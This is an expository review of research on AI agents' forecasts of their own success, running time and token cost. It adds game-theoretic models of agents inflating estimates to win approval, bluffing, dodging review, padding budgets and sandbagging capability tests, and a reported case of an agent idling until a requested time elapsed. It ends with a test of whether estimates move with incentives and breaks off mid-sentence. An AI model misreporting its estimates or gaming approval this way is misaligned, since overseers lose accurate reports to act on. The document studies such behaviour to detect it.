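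A model may also respond to an incentive that nobody mentioned. "Here is a task you will be asked to complete" sounds like a job interview, and a model trained on human writing may have learned to answer as applicants do. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent has an incentive to justify an action it has already committed to. That incentive can't fully explain overconfidence, because models are overconfident before they commit to anything. They also overrate work that isn't their own. When Kaddour and colleagues had models judge one another's patches on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches above Gemini's (74% against 51%), but Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own (91% against 72%).

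General optimism about work doesn't fit well either, because in *AgentTime* (2026) GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tended to forecast longer running times than they needed. Barkan and colleagues varied the stakes between their three experiments, but they also changed the tasks and the form of the question, so comparing the results can't show whether the forecasts responded to the stakes.

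## How well agents forecast their own time and cost

Agents overestimate their chance of success and underestimate how much money they will need, but recent agents mostly overestimate how long their runs will take. Their overconfidence about success would lead one to expect underestimates of both money and time, so any explanation of why self-estimates go wrong has to account for errors in both directions.

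### Forecasts of running time

*AgentTime* provides the most recent evidence on time, using 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks that range from science questions to automated research. It asked each agent, "How long will it take you to complete this task?" The same agent then did the task in a separate session with no time limit, while an outside timer recorded the run. Separate sessions matter because an agent that forecasts and works in the same session could make a padded forecast come true by working slowly.

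GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Claude Fable 5.1 worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Typical miss, in either direction | 3.8× | 2.9× | 2.6× |
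| Average overestimate | about 3× | 1.4× | 1.3× |

The typical miss counts overestimates and underestimates equally, so forecasting 30 minutes for a 10-minute run and forecasting 10 minutes for a 30-minute run are both threefold misses. In the average overestimate, errors in opposite directions cancel. Comparing the two measures shows that Fable's forecasts were about as scattered as Astra's but only slightly too long on average, while most of Sol's error was a consistent overestimate.

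All three agents gave the same median forecast, although their median running times differed by a factor of two. Sol's error was larger mainly because it finished sooner. Sol's forecasts seem to reflect the kind of task more than the agent doing it. The same may be true of Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts of success.

### Constant bias and insensitivity to length

Suppose three tasks take 1, 4 and 20 minutes. One agent forecasts 3, 12 and 60 minutes, and another forecasts 15 minutes for each. Both overestimate by a factor of about three on average. An overseer can correct the first agent's forecasts perfectly by dividing them by three, but no correction to the second agent's forecasts would let her identify the longest task, because all three forecasts are the same.

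The *AgentTime* researchers separated these two faults by fitting a line to the logarithms of the forecast $\hat T$ and the running time $T$:

$$\log \hat T = \alpha + \beta \log T + \varepsilon$$

Doubling the running time multiplies the fitted forecast by $2^\beta$. $\beta$ is 1 for the agent that always triples the true time, whose bias is captured by $\alpha$, and 0 for the agent that always answers 15 minutes.

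The slope was 0.89 for both Sol and Fable and 1.12 for Astra, so when a task took Sol twice as long, its forecast was about 85% longer. Each agent did each task only once, and random variation in running times flattens a fitted line, so the true slopes may be slightly steeper. Sol therefore overestimates by close to a constant factor, and if it forecasts 20 minutes for the login bug, the overseer's best guess should be about seven. She should still expect a large error on any one task, because Fable's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 even though they had almost no average bias.

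The same researchers found much flatter forecasts in preliminary tests of Claude Code and Codex on ProgramBench, where the agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 wrote their forecasts on the first line of their output, before starting work. Both tended to forecast about an hour and a half whatever the task, with slopes of 0.24 and 0.19. Opus runs happened to average 85 minutes, so 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true time. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and only 1% of its forecasts came that close. Someone who looked only at average error would have wrongly concluded that Opus could predict how long each task would take.

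Press reports of a tenfold overestimate and of self-ratings about 20 points too high both come from this project, but they describe different agents. Sol made the tenfold overestimate on tasks it had completed almost perfectly, from an earlier version of the suite. Its overestimate fell to about threefold in the later experiment, perhaps because the earlier suite had more short science questions, where forecasts overshot most. The 20-point figure is the average by which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own ProgramBench scores. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually rated its work more than 10 points too low when asked in a separate message after it had finished.

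### Earlier models and short tasks

Overestimates of time go back at least to GPT-4o. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text. The models then took between 1 and 90 seconds. The paper's headline result, an overestimate of four to seven times, applies only to the two commercial models, GPT-5 (a median of 6.1 times) and GPT-4o (3.6 times). Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated their times, and their forecasts had no clear relationship to the real durations.

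Garikaparthi also asked four models which of two tasks would take longer. Eleven of the pairs were chosen to mislead, with the task labeled harder finishing sooner. GPT-5 got two of the eleven right, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it judged duration by how hard the task looked. The other three models were near chance on these pairs, so the evidence for this pattern comes from one model and eleven questions.

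### Working to the clock and looking back

If agents had a good sense of time and merely overstated their forecasts, that sense should show in other ways. *AgentTime* tested this by telling agents to work on a task "for a full" 5 minutes, 20 minutes or some other period. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the requested time increased 16-fold, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol five times and Fable just under twice.

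Astra's typical miss on these requests was only 1.18-fold, against 2.9-fold for its forecasts. It could keep to a given time because it could check a clock, but a clock doesn't help predict how long a task will take. Astra also didn't always spend the time working. The researchers read transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on multi-step tasks. Near the end, the agent was still making progress in 11 runs and re-checking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then told the computer to sleep until the time was up. Across the whole suite, the longest requested time for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the extra time raised Astra's score on only 23% of tasks.

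The researchers also asked agents how long their finished runs had taken, using 23 tasks with no requested duration. With the session intact, the estimates were close, and Sol's were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcript, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. The edited transcript also lacked the agents' encrypted reasoning, which may account for some of the difference. Short science questions caused most of Sol's and Astra's error. Without them, the typical error fell to a factor of 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

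Agents appear to estimate elapsed time from the transcript, as any reader could. In one of the preliminary studies, the number of events visible in a transcript correlated with running time at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own reports correlated slightly less, at 0.86 and 0.48. There is no transcript before a run starts, so it is less likely that Sol privately knew its tasks would take six minutes when it estimated 15, though an agent could know its usual speed without sensing time pass.

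### Forecasts of cost

Providers charge for agents by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each model explored the code with its usual tools and forecast how many tokens a fix would take, but did not attempt the fix. In separate runs, it attempted every task four times.

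The agents' forecasts were only loosely related to the number of tokens they used. The best correlation was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so a straight-line fit on its forecasts would account for about 15% of the variation between tasks. The best correlation for input tokens was 0.38, for Kimi K2. Every model underestimated both kinds of token, and the input errors were worse. Input forecasts stayed within a narrow range, while actual use ran into the millions.

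The prompt included a worked example with a forecast of about 1.27 million tokens, and the agents might have kept their own forecasts too close to it. Bai and colleagues tested this by removing the example for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that still followed the instructions without it. The underestimates got worse and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example had been making the forecasts more accurate.

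A forecast of this kind also costs money. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, forecasting a task cost more than twice as much as doing it, so an overseer may not want to pay for a forecast just to decide whether to approve the task. The forecast cost about a third as much as the task for Sonnet 4.5 and less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

### Why long runs cost so much

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software sends it the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose the first call reads $L$ tokens and each call adds $g$ tokens to the conversation. Over $K$ calls the model reads

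$$KL + g\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. With a 5,000-token start and 1,500 tokens added per call, 20 calls read 385,000 tokens and 40 calls read 1.37 million. An agent that correctly expected 20 calls but forgot that the conversation would grow would forecast 100,000, about a quarter of the true figure.

Real runs grow unevenly, because opening a large file adds far more text than renaming a variable. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, give an exact rule for joining two stretches of a run, A and then B:

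$$C_{AB} = (n_A + n_B)L_A + b_A + b_B + n_B\,g_A$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls in a stretch, $L_A$ the length of the conversation when A begins, $g_A$ the length that A adds to it, and $b$ the number of tokens a stretch uses beyond re-reading its own starting text. A forecaster could easily miss the formula's last term, which arises because every token A leaves in the conversation is re-read on each of B's calls. If an agent opens a 10,000-token log file with 30 calls still to go, re-reading the file will add 300,000 tokens to the total.

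Providers store text that the model has already processed and charge much less for reading it again. Even so, Bai and colleagues found that re-read text was Sonnet 4.5's largest expense at every stage of the work. The other costs were less regular and jumped when the agent opened a new file, ran tests or wrote a long passage.

### Forecasts and alerts during a run

Since costs depend heavily on what happens along the way, an agent should be able to improve its forecast as it works. *BAGEN* tests this with five models on puzzles, search questions, software repair and a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded complete runs and replayed them up to each turn. At each turn, they told the agent what it had spent so far and asked it either to give a range for the remaining budget or to declare the task impossible.

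In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the agents' forecast ranges were too low more often than too high. On software repair, the range contained the true figure 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 6.5% for Qwen3 235B. Agents also raised alerts late. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget, and this rate dropped sharply only in the final fifth.

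Late alerts still have some value. Stopping each run the first time its agent declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed runs used, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these judgments about the puzzles. After training on examples, its accuracy at distinguishing feasible tasks from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%. They concluded that the model already had this ability and needed only to learn how to express it, which would make the gap an innocent reporting gap. But a model might make much of the same gain just by learning how often the puzzles end in failure. Precise ranges were harder to learn. Even after further training by reinforcement learning, the model's ranges contained the true figure only 47%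 of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues compared agents' forecasts with those of TokenCast, a separate statistical program that the researchers had trained on records of past runs. TokenCast uses features such as the length of the last call, how many items on the agent's plan are unfinished and how many recent calls made no progress. The table gives average errors in tokens for GPT-5.4 on software repair, where the median run used roughly 250,000 to 310,000 tokens.

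| | Agent's own forecast | Always guessing the past median | TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, before the run | 152,000 | 179,000 | 144,000 |
| Remaining cost, during the run | 126,000 | 130,000 | 80,000 |

Inspecting the code before the run helped the agent beat a constant guess, and TokenCast did only slightly better than the agent. During the run, the agent could consult its own record but hardly beat the constant guess. The record evidently contained useful information, but the agent may not have known how to interpret it because, unlike TokenCast, it hadn't seen many other runs.

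This pattern also held across four sets of tasks and six models. TokenCast's errors were on average 2% larger than those of the best competing method before the run, but 28% smaller after calls had finished.

Agents were also too sure of their forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the total cost 90% of the time, and the agents' ranges contained it 53% of the time. TokenCast's ranges contained it 82% of the time but were about twice as wide.

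### Differences between runs of the same task

Part of the error in any cost forecast is unavoidable, because the same agent can spend very different amounts on the same task. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and that the difference could reach thirtyfold. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, and the expensive runs contained much more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

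Variation between runs limits how accurate a forecast can be. If a task's costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the most expensive of four runs typically costs twice the cheapest, a rough calculation shows that a forecaster who knew the curve exactly would still miss a single run by a factor of about 1.3. Agents' errors are much larger, so on an ordinary task most of the error comes from the forecaster. On a task where costs vary thirtyfold, no single figure could be reliable. Costs also vary the most between runs on expensive tasks, which are the ones an overseer would most want forecast, so forecasts for those tasks are the least reliable.

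Random variation between runs doesn't explain the weak correlations very well either. Bai and colleagues averaged token use over the four runs of each task, which should have removed much of that variation.

Uneven costs can also make an honest agent seem to understate them on purpose. Suppose nine runs in ten cost $2 and the tenth gets stuck and costs $20. The average is $3.80, but an agent asked what the task will cost may reasonably say $2. An overseer who compares forecasts with her monthly bill will find that the forecasts are too low by almost half. She can avoid this by asking for the average or a range. Uneven costs can't be the main cause of the underestimates in the *BAGEN* tests, however. An agent that always forecast the median cost would be too low about as often as too high, and the agents tested were too low more often.

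### Padding, low-balling and honest error

Overstating time could be padding to leave room to finish early, and understating tokens could be low-balling to win approval, but neither motive by itself predicts both errors. An agent that wanted room to spare should overstate both time and tokens, and one that wanted approval should understate both.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, the time and cost results come from different models on different tasks, and none of these studies reports both forecasts from the same agent for the same job. Second, a more complicated motive could also produce the pattern. An agent might have learned that overseers reject expensive work but tolerate slow work, and so understate its cost while allowing itself plenty of time. That would be strategic misreporting, and the forecasts should change if the overseer began to care about speed instead of money. None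 of these studies tested for that change. *AgentTime*, Garikaparthi, and Bai and colleagues offered the agents no reward for a high or low figure.

One result does count against padding. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime*, Fable 5 and Sol forecast slightly shorter times for themselves than for "a frontier AI agent". An agent that was padding its own estimates should have forecast longer times for itself, unless it took "a frontier AI agent" to include itself.

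The same study tested a rival explanation, that agents repeat the durations people report for similar work, because their training text describes human labour far more often than the work of agents. If they did this, they would give the same forecast for themselves as for a skilled professional. But Fable's forecasts for a professional were about four times as long as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of a programming language, Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. Changing "complete" to "finish" shifted the forecasts by only about 10%, so the difference wasn't just sensitivity to wording.

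A weaker version is still possible, in which agents start from human durations and don't shorten them enough. On short tasks, the agents didn't claim to be faster than a person, and their forecasts were furthest above the true time. This version would also explain why the small open models in the Garikaparthi study didn't overestimate, if they made similar guesses but ran more slowly. It is still a conjecture, but researchers could test it directly by running the same model on faster and slower hardware and checking whether its forecasts change once it has information about its speed.

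Garikaparthi points out that a model has no access to its own speed, which depends on hardware, network delays and how many other users the provider is serving. That could make forecasts inaccurate, but it doesn't explain why they are too long. A lack of information about the task doesn't seem to explain it either. In *AgentTime*, giving agents the documentation, and then a sandbox to explore, didn't consistently improve their forecasts, and Sol's became longer.

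The obvious explanation for low token forecasts is that models neglect the growing conversation, which they re-read at each turn. This would make underestimates worse for input than for output, as Bai and colleagues found. But they did not test this explanation separately, and it can't be complete, because the models underestimated output tokens too. The token budgets in *BAGEN* count only the new tokens at each turn, which leaves out most of the re-reading, yet forecasts there were still too low.

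Agents may also expect their work to go too smoothly, with too few wrong turns and repeated tests. This could reconcile the two errors, because an agent that expects too few calls can still overestimate time if it expects each call to take too long. Suppose the agent facing the login bug expects 10 calls of two minutes each but will need 20 calls of 20 seconds. It forecasts 20 minutes for a run that takes less than seven. If its conversation starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 per call, it also forecasts about 118,000 input tokens but will use 385,000. Its forecasts are sincere, and the same expectation of a smooth run would lead it to overrate its chance of success. This is conjecture too, but a simple experiment could test it by asking agents to forecast their calls, minutes and tokens, then comparing all three with the actual figures.

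## When an agent gains by misreporting

Most experiments that found agents misjudging their chances of success, completion times and costs gave them no incentive to report one figure over another. An overseer who acts on an estimate may give the agent a reason to misreport, and economists have modeled how a self-interested informant should respond. Their models predict which agents will misreport and by how much. In some of these models, an agent with perfectly accurate beliefs gives estimates that look miscalibrated.

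### Messages that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't in itself reduce the sender's payoff and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. They proved that the sender in effect divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

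Suppose an overseer decides how much freedom to give a coding agent, on a scale from 0 (she approves every command) to 1 (it works unsupervised). She wants the setting to equal the agent's chance of success, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent knows its chance exactly but wants the setting 0.05 higher. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the setting they want. Exact reports can't last, because if the overseer takes them at face value, an agent with a 0.60 chance states 0.65, and if she learns to subtract 0.05, it states 0.70.

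Vaguer messages can be stable. The most informative stable arrangement has three messages: "low" for chances below 0.13, "medium" for 0.13 to 0.47, and "high" for anything above. The overseer responds with a setting at the middle of the reported interval, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An agent with a 0.47 chance would prefer a setting of 0.52, which is about as far from 0.30 as from 0.73, so it gains nothing by switching from "medium" to "high".

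If *d* is the extra freedom that the agent wants, *N* different messages can last in this example only when

$$2N(N-1)\,d < 1$$

That allows three messages when *d* is 0.05, two when it is 0.10, and only one when it is 0.25 or more, in which case the overseer learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

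The overseer in this model knows the agent's bias and interprets each message correctly, so the agent doesn't fool her on average, but she does lose detail. An agent that states 0.73 might convey only "high". Cheap talk therefore doesn't predict persistent overconfidence unless the overseer takes the figures too literally.

An agent that wants approval whatever its chance of success has even less reason to be informative. Such agents will all send whichever message wins approval, so the overseer can't learn anything from them unless exaggeration carries a penalty. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes situations between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but can't lie. An overseer who scores estimates against outcomes creates such a situation, because her agents can state any figure but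 expect a lower score for a false one.

### Paying for accuracy and for approval

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected payment by stating her true belief. This works if she cares only about the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied experts who also have a stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. If her honest forecast falls just short of the figure at which the mayor would rent the hall, she gains by overstating the chance of rain. Keeping that figure secret weakens the temptation but doesn't remove it, since she may guess roughly what it is.

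Lovén and Tarkoma apply the same idea to AI agents that ask for permission to act. The overseer pays for each report twice, once through a score for accuracy and once through the approval it wins. Under the Brier score, an agent with a true chance *p* that reports *r* has an expected penalty of

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The agent can't change the last term, so misreporting costs it $(r-p)^2$. If approval is worth *v* in the same units and the overseer approves a report of *r* with probability $a(r)$, the agent chooses *r* to maximise

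$$v\,a(r) - (r-p)^2$$

An overseer could try approving each request with a probability equal to the reported figure. With *v* at 0.04, every agent would then report 0.02 more than its true chance, capped at 1. She could easily subtract the excess, but her decisions would still be poor, since an agent with a 0.30 chance would be approved 32% of the time. To approve the good agents and refuse the bad ones, she needs approval to rise sharply somewhere, and agents just short of that point then gain by overstating. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule is best for her, provided approval isn't worth too much to the agent. Honesty is every agent's best choice only under approval rules that ignore the report.

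### An example with exact beliefs

Suppose an overseer gains $20 if a run succeeds, loses $30 if it fails, and neither gains nor loses if she refuses permission. She breaks even at a 0.60 chance of success, so she wants to approve only agents with at least that chance. Approval is still worth 0.04 to the agent.

If she approves every report of 0.60 or more, agents with chances as low as 0.40 will report 0.60, because exaggerating lowers their expected score by at most 0.2² = 0.04. She should require a report of at least 0.80 instead.

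| Agent's true chance | Cost of stating 0.80 | What it states | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.50 | refused |
| 0.55 | 0.0625 | 0.55 | refused |
| 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.80 | approved |
| 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.80 | approved |
| 0.90 | none, as 0.90 already passes | 0.90 | approved |

An agent at exactly 0.60 breaks even. Agents above 0.60 get approval, while those below it would lose more than they gain by seeking it, so the overseer makes the same decisions she would make if she knew the agents' beliefs.

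The reports are still miscalibrated. If true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a fifth of the agents have chances between 0.60 and 0.80. They all report 0.80 but succeed 70% of the time. Their belief error is zero, and their reporting gap averages 0.10. Every other agent reports its true chance, so the population's ECE is only 0.02. An overseer would probably take that as a sign of honesty.

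The distribution of reports is more revealing than the ECE. No agent reports a figure between 0.60 and 0.80, and a fifth of them report exactly 0.80. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that honest reports can't produce such a spike if the agents' chances are spread smoothly. Honest agents that favour round numbers could produce one, but they would have less reason to leave a gap below it.

For the Brier score, the right bar is the overseer's break-even chance plus the square root of *v*, regardless of how many good or bad agents there are. The bar does depend on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the same prize and break-even chance give a bar of about 0.73.

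Because of the square root, making accuracy a hundred times as important relative to approval reduces the largest exaggeration only tenfold, from 0.20 to 0.02. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents competing for a limited number of places. However heavily the overseer weights the Brier score, an agent close enough to the cut-off still gains by exaggerating, because winning a place is worth a fixed amount and the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny.

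An agent can gain by misreporting even without a sharp bar. In the example, the overseer could let the probability of approval rise evenly from zero at 0.70 to one at 0.80, and the same agents would still report 0.80. If the probability rose more slowly, some agents just above 0.60 would report less than 0.80 and risk refusal.

If the prize for approval is large enough, no fixed bar will keep out all the agents below the right cut-off. When approval is worth 0.25, every agent with a chance of success above 0.50 will state 1.00 if the bar requires it. The overseer can restore the right cut-off of 0.60 by approving a random 64% of the agents that state 1.00. Stating 1.00 then gains an agent 0.16 on average, which is exactly what an agent with a 0.60 chance loses by exaggerating. But the overseer also turns away 36% of the agents she wants to approve.

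### When the inflation does harm

Lovén and Tarkoma distinguish uses in which the overseer needs only the right decision from uses in which somebody needs the number itself. An inflated estimate does no harm at a simple approval gate if the threshold allows for the inflation, but it does harm if a clinician reads it as a risk, if somebody averages it with other inflated forecasts, or if it is used to set a price. Routing software that compares two agents' stated chances of success would also go wrong, since an agent that states 0.80 might have a true chance of only 0.60.

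The overseer must also know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If she sets the bar at 0.80 but approval is worth 0.09 to the agent, she admits agents whose chances of success are as low as 0.50. If approval is worth only 0.01, she refuses agents with chances between 0.60 and 0.70. Lovén and Tarkoma note that these values come from the agent's training, so she has to estimate them. Their model covers only a single decision, in which the agent reports one number and either succeeds or fails.

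Another assumption is that the agent's beliefs are accurate, and the evidence on coding agents makes this doubtful. An agent that sincerely overestimates its chance of success by 0.15 will raise its report to the bar whenever it believes that chance is 0.60, and so win approval when its true chance is 0.45. The bar compensates for the gap between what the agent believes and what it reports, but not for the error in the belief itself.

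It is also difficult to score the estimate of an agent the overseer has refused. She can do so only if she finds out whether the agent would have succeeded, and she may never run the task. Boutilier acknowledges that it is harder to pay forecasters properly when the outcome depends on the decision in this way.

Finally, the agent has to act as if it were maximising its payoff. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents? (2026)* offers some evidence that agents do this. Its language-model agents stated preferences to a system that assigned places, and they misreported extensively when the system rewarded it. Systems designed to make honesty the best policy worked even better on them than on people. However, stating a preference is easier than estimating one's own chance of success. If an agent can't work out where the threshold is, its reports won't cluster neatly at 0.80.

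### Reputation without a score

Many users don't score an agent's estimates or commit to an approval rule in advance. In the Confidence Game, a model by Arghal and colleagues, the agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds, and only the risk to its reputation deters it from misreporting.

The game has two rounds, and in each one the user has a task to complete. Suppose the task is worth $10 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort she values at $6, or she can pay the agent $2 to try. Delegating is better for her if the agent's chance of success is above 0.60. Each task is either easy for the agent, with a 0.90 chance of success, or hard, with a 0.30 chance. The agent knows which it is and reports high or low confidence.

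Agents differ in ability and honesty. An agent's ability determines how often a task is easy for it. Honest agents report truthfully, while strategic agents maximise their fees. The user doesn't know an agent's ability or whether it is honest, but she updates her beliefs about both after each round. She sees an outcome only if she delegates.

A user who expects honest reports blames failures on bad luck, which gives a strategic agent a reason to misreport. In this example, even easy tasks fail one time in ten, so a strategic agent with a hard task can report high confidence, collect $2, fail, and keep its reputation. Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents don't report honestly in equilibrium in either round.

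### Full inflation, partial inflation and under-reporting

How often a strategic agent bluffs on hard tasks depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. Suppose a user delegates only after a high report and expects strategic agents to bluff on every hard task. If she would still trust the agent after a failure, it loses nothing by bluffing, so it bluffs on every hard task.

Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of failing a hard task, and the client would stop trusting it after a failed bluff but not after a successful one. Bluffing then carries a 70% chance of losing the next fee, so the agent bluffs on every hard task if today's fee is worth more to it than 70% of the next one. If the client would stop trusting it whatever the outcome, the agent bluffs only if today's fee is worth more to it than the full next fee.

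More patient agents bluff only some of the time. If they always bluffed, they would lose too much after a failure. But if they stopped, the user would go back to blaming failures on bad luck, and they could again bluff without penalty. In the main case, they bluff just often enough that a single failure leaves the user exactly undecided about trusting them again.

This rate can be calculated. Say half of all agents are able and find 60% of tasks easy, while the rest find only 20% easy. For patient agents, Arghal and colleagues' formulas then give:

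| Share of agents the user believes are honest | Hard tasks on which strategic agents bluff |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 90% | 100% |

A more trusting user blames more failures on bad luck, so strategic agents can bluff more often before a failure ruins them. Within the range where agents bluff only sometimes, greater patience on their part changes how often the user forgives a failure but doesn't make them bluff less.

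An agent under-reports when it claims low confidence on an easy task, and it normally gives up a fee by doing so. A low report on a hard task can keep the agent from failing in front of the user, but that report is true. Under-reporting can benefit the agent only if the user treats low reports at least as favourably as high ones. She would do so only if she believed that fewer than half of agents are honest and that strategic agents report low confidence on easy tasks and high confidence on some hard ones. Such an equilibrium exists mathematically, but real users seem unlikely to read reports this way.

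Some of these results depend on simplifications. The game has only two rounds, two levels of difficulty and two possible reports, and the user never delegates just to learn about the agent. Arghal and colleagues also exclude equilibria in which the user turns the agent away in the final round even though both would do better if she trusted a high report. Without that restriction, honest reporting in the first round can be part of an equilibrium, but only where the report doesn't affect what the agent earns. The theorems are a better guide to the direction of misreporting than to its size, and the language model that played the agent bluffed less than they predict.

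### Being chosen for a task

Laboratory experiments have shown that language models inflate their confidence when it helps them get selected. Zhou and colleagues fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked it to report its confidence again under different payoffs. When the most confident agents were selected, reported confidence rose by an average of 0.218 compared with a neutral repeat of the question. The increase can't have come from better work, because the answers were fixed. Adding a Brier score cut the increase to 0.070, but about half of the agents that could cross the cut-off by exaggerating still did so.

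In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) list the gaming of capability claims among 13 risks for companies whose agents share out work. A company that assigns work based on such claims, or on bids, needs the agents' stated confidence to be calibrated.

Some proposed systems are more likely to select agents that report high confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which agents bid for tasks by stating how confident they are that they can do them well. It recommends also using agents' past success rates, because language models often overrate themselves. Whether a deployed agent gains anything by winning a bid depends on its training, since the system may select confident agents even if none has learned to seek selection.

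### Rewards during training

Training could give an agent that motive because it strengthens whatever behaviour received a high reward. If the reward depends on both accuracy and permission to act, training should favour the same exaggeration as in the approval model. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that developers could reduce the exaggeration by giving accuracy more weight.

Leng and colleagues found that the reward models they tested gave higher scores for stated confidence itself, whether or not the estimate won approval. If that reward rose linearly with the stated figure, and a Brier score rewarded accuracy, the agent would raise every report by the same amount, capped at the top of the scale. The agent might keep doing this even on tasks where it gained nothing by it, which would be a trained reporting habit even though the same arithmetic explains its origin. It is still hypothetical that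 rewarding confident answers leads an agent to inflate its estimates to win approval.

### Avoiding review and influencing budgets

The next cases are also hypothetical. They are arguments about what could pay, not findings about deployed agents.

Review creates much the same incentive as approval. If work with a low estimate goes to a human reviewer who sometimes rejects it, and rejection lowers the agent's reward, the agent gains by stating an estimate just high enough to avoid review. This may be harder to deter than exaggeration at an approval gate, because an overseer who checks none of the work that skipped review may never learn which high estimates were wrong, and so can't penalise them.

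An agent can gain by padding its budget request, because running out of money usually hurts it more than leaving some unspent. In the earlier example, an agent's runs cost $2 nine times in ten and $20 otherwise. If each dollar over budget hurts it more than nine times as much as each unspent dollar, it does best by asking for $20, although its average cost is $3.80. That is misreporting if the overseer asked for the average, but a reasonable answer if she asked for a budget that would always be enough. An agent might pad its time estimate for the same reason, if finishing late hurts it more than finishing early.

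When agents compete for work, they gain by understating their costs instead. Under the routing rule in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, the weaker agent can keep a task with a lower chance of success if it states a lower remaining cost. When a failure costs $50, claiming a remaining cost of zero instead of $2 lowers the required chance from 0.84 to 0.80. The agent could get the same result by overstating its chance of success by 0.04, so understating the cost adds little. It matters much more when a failure costs only $5, because each dollar taken off the stated cost then has the same effect as adding 0.20 to the stated chance of success.

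A low quote can also benefit the agent after the work has begun. Suppose an agent quotes $2, spends it, and then asks for $1 more to finish. The overseer may sensibly agree, because starting again with another agent would cost more than $1. She can discourage low quotes like this by taking the original quote into account when she assigns the next job.

In the approval model, an agent never gains by understating its chance of success, as long as higher reports are at least as likely to win approval. It could gain under a different payoff. For example, an agent rewarded for beating its own forecasts would gain by forecasting low, because the target would be easier to beat, as long as the forecast wasn't so low that the overseer gave the task to another agent.

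An agent might also misreport to hide an ability. Arghal and colleagues cite work showing that models can selectively underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities when researchers prompt or train them to. That work concerns performance rather than forecasts, but an agent that meant to fail such a test would also have reason to predict failure, since a confident forecast followed by a poor result could attract attention. Its forecast would then match its result, so a calibration check would not detect the misreporting.

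## Testing whether estimates move with incentives

An agent that misreports for gain should change its estimate when the gain changes, and an overseer can check for this without knowing what the agent believes. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 60% chance of fixing a login bug, and reports that. If the overseer then tells it that the job will go to whichever agent gives the highest estimate, it learns nothing about the bug. If its estimate rises to 80% anyway, the increase probably reflects a change in what it reports, not in what it believes.

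### How the test works

The overseer picks a batch of tasks and holds constant everything the agent could use to judge them: the description, the files it may read, the model and its settings. She asks for an estimate of each task in three separate sessions, so the agent can't see its earlier answers. In the neutral session, the prompt says nobody will act on the estimate. In another, the job goes to the agent with the highest estimate, and in the third it goes to the agent with the lowest. For each task, she subtracts the neutral estimate from each of the other two, then averages the differences over the batch.

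If *b* is the agent's belief and *g* its reporting gap, the difference on one task is

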